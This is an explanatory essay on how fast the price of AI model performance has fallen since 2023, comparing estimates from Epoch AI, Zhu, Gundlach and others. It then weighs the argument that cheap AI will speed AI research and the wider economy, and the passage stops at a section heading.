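# Falling inference costs and AI-accelerated research as drivers of a rapid economic transition

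## The argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. Companies sell access to them and charge by the amount of text processed. Since 2023, the price of work of a given quality from these models has fallen many times over. Over the same period, the companies that build the models have begun to use them for part of their own programming and research. Some forecasters argue from these two trends that cheap AI will speed up the development of better AI, and that the economy will change within years rather than decades.

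The argument has six premises.

1. The price of a given level of AI performance falls fast.
2. Cheaper and better AI does more of the work of building AI.
3. AI progress therefore speeds up.
4. That progress lowers prices and raises ability again.
5. Firms adopt AI as its cost falls and its ability rises.
6. Adoption shows up quickly in output and jobs.

Premises 2 to 4 describe a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Premises 5 and 6 describe how the results spread to the rest of the economy. A reader can accept one part and reject the other. An economist might expect cheap AI to spread through offices but doubt that it does much for AI research, and an AI researcher might think the reverse.

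The loop is the oldest part of the argument. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to dispute it. The fullest recent defence is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI can do all of AI research, better software alone could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. CFG, a European think tank, describes a cycle that includes the wider economy and relies more on money and less on automated research than Forethought's: more capable AI wins customers, the customers justify spending on infrastructure, and the infrastructure cuts costs and speeds up development.

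### Building, running and paying for a model

A developer first trains a model by having computers process huge amounts of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it can predict and then produce useful text. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The developer pays the large cost of training before the first customer arrives, and each question then adds a small inference cost.

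Developers count and bill inference in tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. They usually post two prices per million tokens, one for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). If a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a customer who sends a 10,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays one cent for the input and half a cent for the output. Many providers also offer a discount on cached tokens, text they have already processed for an earlier request. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical tests for AI models, reports costs in dollars per task, calculated by multiplying the tokens each model used by the published prices, with the separate rate for cached tokens.

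Posted input prices in the data behind *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) range from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. The median fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but it combines the weak and strong models on sale at the time, so it is a poor measure of the price of any particular quality of work.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too. A model with half the token price that writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much per task. A speaker in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that the accuracy of reasoning models on many tasks improves as more is spent on running them. A commentary from the research group Epoch AI adds that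 reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has made it possible for models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with outputs of any length, in large part because the newer models can make good use of longer outputs.

An agent is a model inside a program, called scaffolding, that lets it work towards a goal in many steps, such as searching the web, running code, reading the result and trying again. Agents matter to the argument because programming and research consist of long sequences of such steps, and because agents use far more tokens than a single question and answer.

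Researchers need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to judge whether two models perform equally well. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Other measures combine several tests. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 essay by Benjamin Dichter, describes one from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a weighted average of nine evaluations with 34% of the weight on multi-step agent work, 24% each on coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% on general ability. Two models with the same average can have different strengths, and a good exam score does not guarantee good work on messy office tasks.

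A model's price depends partly on who is allowed to run it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so any company with suitable chips can host the model and sell access, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls who sells access, which leaves more room for a profit margin. Researchers who want to separate technical progress from shrinking margins therefore look at open-weight prices, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) did in *The Price of Progress*.

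The last group of terms concerns computing power, or compute, which AI developers use for three things. Training compute goes into the runs that produce a model. Experiment compute goes into trial runs that test ideas and never reach the public. Inference compute runs finished models, both for customers and for the developer's own staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. This matters for the loop because cheaper inference gives a company more AI workers for its money but does not by itself supply the chips those workers need to test their ideas.

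### Converting between measures of growth

Writers on AI report growth as percentages, multiples, doubling times and logarithms, often for the same quantity. One example is enough to learn the conversions. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter. A price that drops 47% keeps 53% of its value. After four quarters it keeps

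0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079,

or about 8% of where it started. One divided by 0.079 is 12.7, so prices divide by about 13 each year. (Multiplying 47% by four would give a fall of 188%, which no price can manage.)

Economists express the same fall as 2.6 log points a year, since the natural logarithm of 13 is about 2.6. Log points are convenient because the effects of separate causes can be added instead of multiplied. If better chips lowered the price by 1.0 log point in a year and better software lowered it by another 1.0, the total fall would be 2.0 log points, which would divide the price by about 7.4. Log points and percentages nearly agree for small changes, so a fall of 0.05 log points is a fall of about 5%. They diverge for large falls because a price can fall by any number of log points but never by more than 100%.

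The table puts the price trend next to three growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Multiple per year | Percentage per year | Log points per year | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a given benchmark score | ÷ 13 | −92% | −2.6 | halves in about 3 months |
| Training compute of leading language models | × 5 | +400% | +1.6 | doubles in 5.2 months |
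| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | × 2.5 | +150% | +0.9 | doubles in 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar | × 1.49 | +49% | +0.4 | doubles in 1.7 years |

Epoch AI also gives growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth is 0.7 of an order of magnitude.

### Cheaper models and more able ones

The argument depends on two kinds of progress that people often confuse. Forethought distinguishes efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly what an older one did but with less computing power, from capability improvements, where a new system does something new or performs more competently. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly an efficiency improvement, since the new model performed similarly and was cheaper to run. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a capability improvement. GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent, while GPT-3 could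 write working computer code.

The two kinds are hard to separate in practice because a developer can turn one into the other. A team that learns to train a model with half the compute can keep the saving or spend the same budget on a larger, more capable model. Developers do both, so buyers see models that the economist Tabarrok calls "smarter and cheaper" in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026).

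A project at CatalystNeuro shows how better models and falling prices combine for a buyer. Dichter and colleagues wanted to know how often scientists reuse the datasets in a public archive called DANDI, which meant having a model read around 10,000 papers and judge each one. In the summer of 2025, no model as good as the one they now use was on sale. By March 2026, running such a model on all the papers would have cost several thousand dollars. By August it cost a little over a hundred, so the team could afford to cover every paper instead of only a sample.

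The main theoretical result of Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is that AI research also needs both kinds of progress, and that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Older models of the loop add up research effort as a single quantity, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats research as a set of different tasks that must all be done. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks ever more cheaply, but the tasks that only people can do limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more of the tasks, but the company has the same inference compute to spread across them, and so no more AI labour than before.

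Forethought and Tadepalli distinguish capability from efficiency differently. If a model writes better code at the same cost, Forethought counts this as a capability improvement, while Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency improvement because capability in Tadepalli's model means only the share of tasks that AI can do at all. An estimate of "efficiency progress" from one account therefore cannot be used in the other without adjustment.

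### How well the evidence supports each premise

The fall in price (premise 1) is the best-measured part of the argument, but its speed depends heavily on how price is defined. Roodman and Bye got the 13-fold annual fall by tracking the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index, which averages posted prices and corrects for the ability of the models on sale. That index fell by only 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. A sceptic can therefore accept that prices are falling but dispute how fast.

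Measurements of AI's share of the work of building AI (premise 2) cover how much AI is used better than what results from that use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure doesn't measure how much additional research resulted, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how that amount responds to more capable models.

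Estimates support the claim that AI progress is speeding up as a result (premise 3), but outsiders can check little of the evidence behind them. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was building AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

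Premise 4 closes the loop, and its support comes mainly from modelling. Past progress lowered prices and raised ability, but researchers dispute whether the loop is strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links: better algorithms yield more capable models from the same training compute, more capable models add to the research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole. Ideas also tend to get harder to find, so Cunningham and colleagues object to Good that even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery required sufficiently more effort than the last. Their rough calculation puts the loop currently below the self-sustaining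 threshold, but getting stronger. Tadepalli, using historical data, finds the odds of a self-sustaining acceleration close to even.

Forecasters also disagree. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would triple its pace by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. The gap between these answers somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the two questions differ and the study is nine months older.

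Premise 5, that firms adopt AI as it gets cheaper and better, combines observation with ordinary economic reasoning. In the DANDI project, a buyer went ahead because the price fell. One case doesn't show how many firms have work waiting for a lower price, or how many are held back by something else.

The claim that adoption quickly changes output and jobs (premise 6) is still conjecture. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Capable agents did not exist for much of that period, so the survey is weak evidence about the effects of current models. But Cunningham and colleagues also explain why the effect might stay small even if AI research speeds up sharply. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can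 check each result quickly, but improve much more slowly at the broad range of work that makes up most of the economy. Premises 2 to 4 would then hold for algorithms, but output and jobs would hardly change.

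## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen

Price at fixed performance is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Researchers find this price at each date and fit a straight line to its logarithm over time. The slope gives the yearly rate of decline, because a price that falls at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

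One performance standard in a 2025 Epoch AI study was a score of 33% on the science exam GPQA Diamond, which the original GPT-4 achieved. The table lists each model that became the cheapest way to reach that score.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
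| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The line that Epoch AI fitted to these six prices runs from about $53 down to about 8 cents, a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give 27-fold a year, so with so few points, fitting a line changes the estimate noticeably. The price also fell unevenly, dropping from $6.00 to 13 cents in less than eleven weeks in early 2024 and then barely moving for seven months. The standard was also low, since each question on the exam has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%.

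### Early estimates

In 2024 the investor Guido Appenzeller estimated that the cost of a given level of model performance falls about tenfold a year. Zhu cites this estimate as the start of this line of research. In 2025 Epoch AI applied the method above to six benchmarks and found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

The top of that range became widely known, but it is based on only four Epoch AI prices over seven months. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $6.00, $2.19 and then $0.12. The figure of 900 comes from extending the fitted trend to a full year. The slowest rates, around ninefold a year, are for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached, which Epoch AI could track for a year and a half or more. Epoch AI noted at the time that the fastest drops were also the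 most recent, and that it was less clear whether they would last.

Both estimates are now history. They describe a market that mostly predates reasoning models, and researchers have since collected far more prices.

### Epoch AI's 2026 study

For *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) worked with Luke Emberson to estimate the average rate of price decline across five benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics and games of skill such as chess. This is the source of the 13-fold annual fall, or 47% a quarter. The detailed data begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye think coarser evidence suggests that the same pace goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

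Epoch AI's 2025 study compared prices per token. In the 2026 study, Roodman and Emberson compared the cost of answering a question, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. According to Zhu, they searched across reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. If a new model can reach the required score with a short answer on its lowest effort setting, the cost at that setting counts as the price.

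The rate depends on the kind of task. Prices fell by 39–43% a quarter on game puzzles (a 7–10-fold drop per year) and by 50–52% a quarter on mathematics (a 16–19-fold drop per year). Even within mathematics, prices can fall unevenly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

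The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the given level of performance. When a model first achieves a score, the price of that score falls by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. In log terms, the annual decline slows from 4.3 to 1.5. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Another likely cause is that developers often reach a new score first by brute force, so the price starts high and has more room to fall. Gundlach and colleagues cite a run of OpenAI's o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI that cost about $3,000 per task.

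The slowdown matters for forecasts because the 13-fold figure averages over recently reached and older performance levels. It therefore overstates how fast the price of 2024-level performance is still falling and understates how fast the price of the performance the best models reached last month is falling.

#### The GPQA Diamond example

Epoch AI's most quoted example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. At the end of January 2025, an OpenAI model achieved that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

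The first model in the example is probably o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, although Roodman and Bye call it o3. They date its release to January 31, 2025, and Tabarrok and TechSpot repeat the name and date. But Epoch AI's table of model releases dates o3 to April 16, 2025. The January date fits o3-mini, which first appears in Zhu's price data in February 2025.

Whichever model it was, the example is not typical. A 725-fold fall over 18 months works out at about 80-fold a year, and about twice that if the period starts in April. Both are faster than the 75-fold pace that Epoch AI found for brand-new standards, and far above the 13-fold average. The example shows what has happened in one favourable case. (For the trend itself, TechSpot reports, Epoch AI's main chart used a stricter standard of 81.25% on the same exam.)

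#### Comparison with older technologies

Epoch AI also compared this fall with those of four earlier technologies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the years each comparison covers. The last column of the table converts Epoch AI's ratios into yearly falls.

| Technology | Years | How many times faster AI's price fell | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2021–2026 | | 92% |
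| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 5% |

The "times faster" figures compare annual price declines in log points. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a decline of 0.14 log points a year. AI prices fall by 2.6 log points a year, about 18 times as fast. The price of DNA sequencing fell each year by about the same proportion as AI prices now fall each quarter.

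It is reasonable to conclude that AI's price has fallen unusually fast, but the exact ratios are less reliable. The comparison sets five years of AI against periods of 21 to 81 years, and an average over decades hides any short period of faster decline. The series for computing stops in 2001 and the one for electricity in 1973. A benchmark score also only approximates what buyers want, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same product in any year.

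### A slower estimate from the same approach

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, or 1.6 to 2.3 log points. Like Roodman and Emberson, they used the cost of running a benchmark instead of the price per token. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

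They did not follow one score at a time. They fitted a single equation to all the scores on a benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The second term accounts for better models costing more, so b₂ is the yearly change in price for a given score. The headline result includes a model only if no earlier model had both a better score and a lower cost. With all models included, the yearly improvement was smaller by almost a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also build models for speed or for skills that the benchmark doesn't test.

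Using one equation for all scores gives a single rate of price decline, which hides a lot of variation. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest score range but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This matches Epoch AI's finding that prices have fallen faster recently, since most of the high scores are recent.

Gundlach and colleagues offer reasons why their rate is so far below Epoch AI's 2025 range. They had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data exclude the earliest period, when prices may have moved unusually fast. They also accounted for the number of tokens each model used, so the long answers of reasoning models offset part of the fall in token prices.

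Counting tokens can also make the measured fall in price larger. Suppose a new model has the same price per token as an old one but reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens. The cost per question has then fallen tenfold. A search across effort settings, like Roodman and Emberson's, will capture this saving. That may help explain why Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher than Gundlach and colleagues', as may the sharp price drops of mid-2026, which came after the latter's data end.

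### Why averages fall more slowly

All the estimates so far track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. A price index tracks prices across the whole market, which can give a very different result from the same price list. Suppose a market has two models in the first year and four in the second.

| Model | Benchmark score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
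| A | 60 | $8 | $8 |
| B | 40 | $2 | $2 |
| C | 80 | not yet on sale | $16 |
| D | 60 | not yet on sale | $1 |

A buyer who needs a score of 60 pays $8 for model A in the first year. In the second year the buyer switches to model D and pays $1, so the price at fixed performance has fallen by 88%.

A matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price, shows no change because A and B cost the same in both years. It leaves out C and D until they have an earlier price for comparison, and by then the saving has already happened.

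The average price is also unchanged, at $4 in both years. This is the geometric mean, which economists prefer for prices because it treats doubling and halving alike. But the average score has risen from 50 to 60, so the typical model is better for the same price. A quality-adjusted index counts that improvement as a price cut. In a regression on this example's data, ten more points of score go with a price about 1.74 times as high among models on sale at the same time. Getting ten more points for the same price is therefore equivalent to dividing the price by 1.74, a fall of 43%.

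The same price list therefore gives falls of 88%, 43% and zero, all correctly calculated. The first is the largest because it depends entirely on model D. The average falls less because it also includes model A, which still costs $8 although D offers the same score for $1.

### Zhu's quality-adjusted index

Zhu did the same kind of calculation on the real market. The November 2026 version of the study uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu first combined the results of 64 benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability, using a method from educational testing that allows for some tests being harder than others, and for some separating strong from weak models better. The index then comes from this regression:

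log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

Here β measures how much more buyers pay for a more able model, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed level of ability changes. Zhu re-estimated the equation over rolling 13-month periods because the premium for ability was shrinking.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 log points (7%) a year. The quality-adjusted index fell by 0.51 log points (about 40%) a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. As in the invented market, the whole fall in the quality-adjusted index came from better models. The average posted price rose by 0.07 log points a year, but the gain in ability was worth 0.58, leaving a net fall of 0.51.

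The price fell in steps, with half of the total fall coming in February and September 2025. New models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano caused the drops in both months, while sellers of older models hardly changed their prices. From January to July 2026, the index had a net rise of 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

That pause seems to conflict with Epoch AI's account, in which some of the sharpest drops came in mid-2026. Timing may explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna came out near the end of July 2026 and a new release can take a month to appear in Zhu's data. Zhu left out August because that month's prices came from a different source with largely different listings. Including August would raise the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.73, but Zhu attributes that month's movement to the change of source. The data through July do show a pause, but it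 is too short, and the data end too early, to show that prices have stopped falling.

Zhu's main index gives every listing the same weight, however many firms buy the model. This probably makes the fall look slower than it was for actual users, who can switch models. For 56 models with usage records from one marketplace in 2025, Zhu found a fall of 1.94 log points when all models counted equally and 3.07 when popular models counted for more. The second figure is higher than Epoch AI's 2.6. But the subset is small, and its unweighted rate is already almost four times that of the full index, so it shows that weighting by usage makes the measured fall faster but gives little evidence of how much.

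Zhu also tried to measure the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but the data do not establish any fall, as all twelve intervals for this part of the study include zero. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's finding because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to assume that it applied to every earlier month. The series also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman and Emberson's data. Zhu states that the series cannot be used to test the decline Epoch AI reports.

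An older OECD index fell at a broadly similar pace to the faster-falling versions of Zhu's index, though it also covers image and audio models. Zhu reports that the OECD index dropped about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 0.88 log points a year.

#### The part of the gap that averaging does not explain

Averaging does not account for the whole difference between Zhu's 0.51 and Epoch AI's 2.6. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, which is close to what Epoch AI does. The lowest price fell by 0.46 log points a year for models better than the median of January 2025, and by 0.84 for models better than three quarters of those on sale at that date. These declines are equivalent to dividing the price by 1.6 and 2.3 a year, compared with 13 for Epoch AI.

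The two calculations still differ in several ways. Zhu used the price per token, so savings from shorter answers don't count. Zhu also measured ability across dozens of benchmarks, and a cheap model that does very well on one exam may fall short on the rest. Zhu's period is shorter and misses any drop after July 2026. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same models and months, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains. Until someone does, 13-fold is best treated as the rate at which the price of reaching particular test scores has fallen, and as a much weaker guide to the price of general ability.

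### The question each rate answers

The estimates are less contradictory than they look, since a reader can match most of them to a different kind of buyer.

| Measure | Question it answers | Log points per year | Prices divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, 2023–2026 (Roodman) | What does a buyer pay who needs one test standard and always switches to the best deal? | 2.6 | 13 |
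| Cost of a given score, 2024–2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) | How fast did that cost fall on average across easy and hard standards? | 1.6–2.3 | 5–10 |
| Cheapest token from a sufficiently able model (Zhu) | How fast does the lowest token price fall for a buyer who needs broad ability? | 0.46–0.84 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Quality-adjusted index (Zhu) | How much less do sellers as a whole charge for the same ability? | 0.51 | 1.7 |
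| Matched-model index (Zhu) | How much have sellers cut prices on models they already offer? | 0.07 | 1.07 |

A software company that tests every new release and can change models in an afternoon sees a price fall close to the one in the first row. A hospital that has spent a year approving one model for clinical use is closer to the last row, and will see almost none of the fall until it approves another. The first two rows are the most relevant to the argument that AI speeds up its own development, because AI companies switch to their own new models immediately. The quality-adjusted index is the natural choice for national statistics. Zhu points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software with matched models and no quality adjustment, a method that misses 86% of the fall on Zhu's figures.

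*Cost-of-Pass* instead defines the price as the expected cost of one correct answer. If each attempt costs 1 cent and the model succeeds one time in four, a correct answer costs 4 cents on average. Under this definition, a cheap but unreliable model no longer looks like a bargain, and researchers can compare a model's cost directly with the cost of hiring an expert. In the study, the cost of solving complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months over a year. The rate again varies with the test. Gundlach and colleagues cite falls of 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

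### Weaknesses in the measurements

#### Benchmark contamination

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers leak into a model's training data. A model trained on them scores higher than its ability warrants. If newer, cheaper models are more contaminated than older ones, the price of a given score falls partly because the score requires less ability.

Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the ability scale. For each benchmark, Zhu tested whether models of similar overall ability but different release years scored differently. This was possible for nine of the ten, and six showed such differences, which are consistent with contamination but don't prove it.

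Zhu then recalculated everything without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the price index fell much more slowly. Zhu's three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's estimated ability gave falls of 0.51, 0.75 and 0.89 log points a year with all ten benchmarks, and 0.34, 0.35 and 0.38 with the remaining four. Two of the last three estimates have intervals that include no fall.

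A price index depends on the size of the gaps in ability between models as well as their order. The order can be clear while the size of the gaps is quite uncertain. Removing the suspect benchmarks changed the measured gaps, which changed the estimated premium that buyers pay for ability. Under two of the three methods, the index's adjustment for model quality fell by about half.

Studies that track the cheapest model to reach a chosen score only need to establish whether a model passes, so the distances between models don't matter much. But these studies usually rely on one benchmark at a time. If a cheap model passes because its training data included the questions, the recorded price drops at once, and no second benchmark corrects the error. Epoch AI's use of five benchmarks in three fields gives some protection. Prices fell at least sevenfold a year on all five, which contamination could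 explain only if it were heavy across very different kinds of test.

#### Small models that test well

Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method known as distillation. The small model is much cheaper to run and can come close to the large one on exam questions. It may not work as well on an unfamiliar job, and the price studies don't measure this because they include any model that reaches the required exam score.

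Epoch AI's 2025 data show how much this can matter. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, set the final and lowest price for 9 of the 21 standards in that study, all nine of them exams in science, mathematics or coding. When Phi 4 came out on December 13, 2024, it matched GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond for 12 cents per million tokens. The study also used Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. By that measure, the cheapest model on Epoch AI's list that day that equalled GPT-4o cost $2.19 per million tokens, 18 times as much.

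The difference soon shrank. DeepSeek-V3 brought the Chatbot Arena price down to 48 cents before the end of the month, and Gemini 2.0 Flash brought it down to 18 cents in early February. In this case the exams dated the price drop a couple of months too early. That error is modest over two years but large in a rate calculated from seven months of data. Human votes are also an imperfect check, since people may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

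#### The choice of benchmark

Published rates of price decline for 2023 to 2026 range from 7-fold a year for game puzzles to 19-fold for mathematics, even within one study using one method. Developers work hardest on skills that sell or attract attention, so prices may fall fastest on the tests that researchers find most convenient. Most of these benchmarks consist of short problems with one right answer. Zhu included two tests of economically valuable work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but had scores for only eleven and twelve models, too few to affect the result. No long-run price series yet exists for ordinary office work.

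#### List prices, discounts and losses

Every study here uses publicly posted prices. Large customers often pay less, through bulk agreements, discounts for work that can wait, or lower rates for cached tokens. Zhu notes that if these discounts grew over the period, the prices firms paid fell faster than the posted ones. Posted prices can also be ambiguous. One model in Zhu's data had three at launch: the developer's introductory rate, the rate recorded by a comparison site, and resellers' rates.

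The opposite worry is that prices are too low to last. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may reflect subsidies rather than lower production costs. Lehr expected the decline to be much slower once those losses were included. Epoch AI's figures can't settle this because they cover prices, not costs. Open-weight models offer a partial check, since the companies that host them have less reason to sell below cost for long. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for closed models fell only slightly faster than prices for open ones, which suggests that subsidies by the big developers are not the main cause of the fall.

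## What buyers pay per task and in total

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, because a buyer's spending depends on three quantities:

spending = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Suppose a firm has a model check 10,000 invoices a month, using 5,000 tokens on each at $2 per million tokens. It uses 50 million tokens a month and pays $100. A year later the price has halved to $1, but the firm has switched to an agent that also looks up each supplier's contract and uses 20,000 tokens per invoice. The firm now pays $200 a month for 200 million tokens, because tokens per invoice quadrupled while the price per token halved. If the results are good enough that the firm also has the agent check 10,000 expense claims a month, at 20,000 tokens each, the bill doubles again to $400.

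Tokens per task have been rising fast. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October. The price per token would have had to fall by 65% to keep the cost of a request the same. The journalist Derek Thompson cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a typical agent job uses 96,000 tokens before it produces an answer. It is unclear how much of this growth is a response to cheaper tokens. The 2026 paper estimates that response, but the sign of the estimate changes with the statistical method, largely because developers send their most complex work to the most able models. There is also no reliable series for the cost of a typical task, since Zhu tried to build one and could not establish that the cost had fallen.

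A buyer's price per token can also rise while posted prices stay the same. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't*, describes Pylon, a customer-support software company whose yearly Anthropic bill was on track to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million without a sudden increase in its employees' AI use. Pylon was about to pass 150 users, which would move it from a plan with usage included to one that bills every token at standard rates.

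### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available at the time has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, based on record scores on GPQA Diamond, the mathematics exam AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer, which outweighed the fall in the price per token. The range is rough because each trend comes from only five to seven models and the data end in November 2025.

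Over the same period, the cost of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, so what a buyer pays depends on how the buyer's needs change. The table below assumes that each year the best model's cost per task rises fivefold and the cost of any given ability falls tenfold.

| Buyer | Cost per task now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the best model | $1.00 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
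| Always stays one year behind the best | $0.02 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Keeps today's best level of ability | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

The second buyer pays a fiftieth as much as the first, but the cost per task grows equally fast for both. The cost falls only for the third buyer, whose needs don't change.

Most real buyers resemble the second. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens sold there came from models scoring 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. But buyers shifted toward higher-scoring models during 2025, raising the index score of the median token from 0.30 to 0.44.

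As a result, the average price OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed that year, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. These averages exclude discounts for cached tokens. Meanwhile, the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers had mostly used falling prices to get better models instead of paying less per token.

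Higher spending also accounts for part of the measured progress in AI. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the scores of the best-value models at each price would have risen if the cost of running the test had stayed the same. Improvement would have been about 50% slower on GPQA Diamond, about 15% slower on AIME, and about 20% slower on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the improvement in mathematics and software therefore did not depend on paying more per answer.

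### Whether the extra cost lasts

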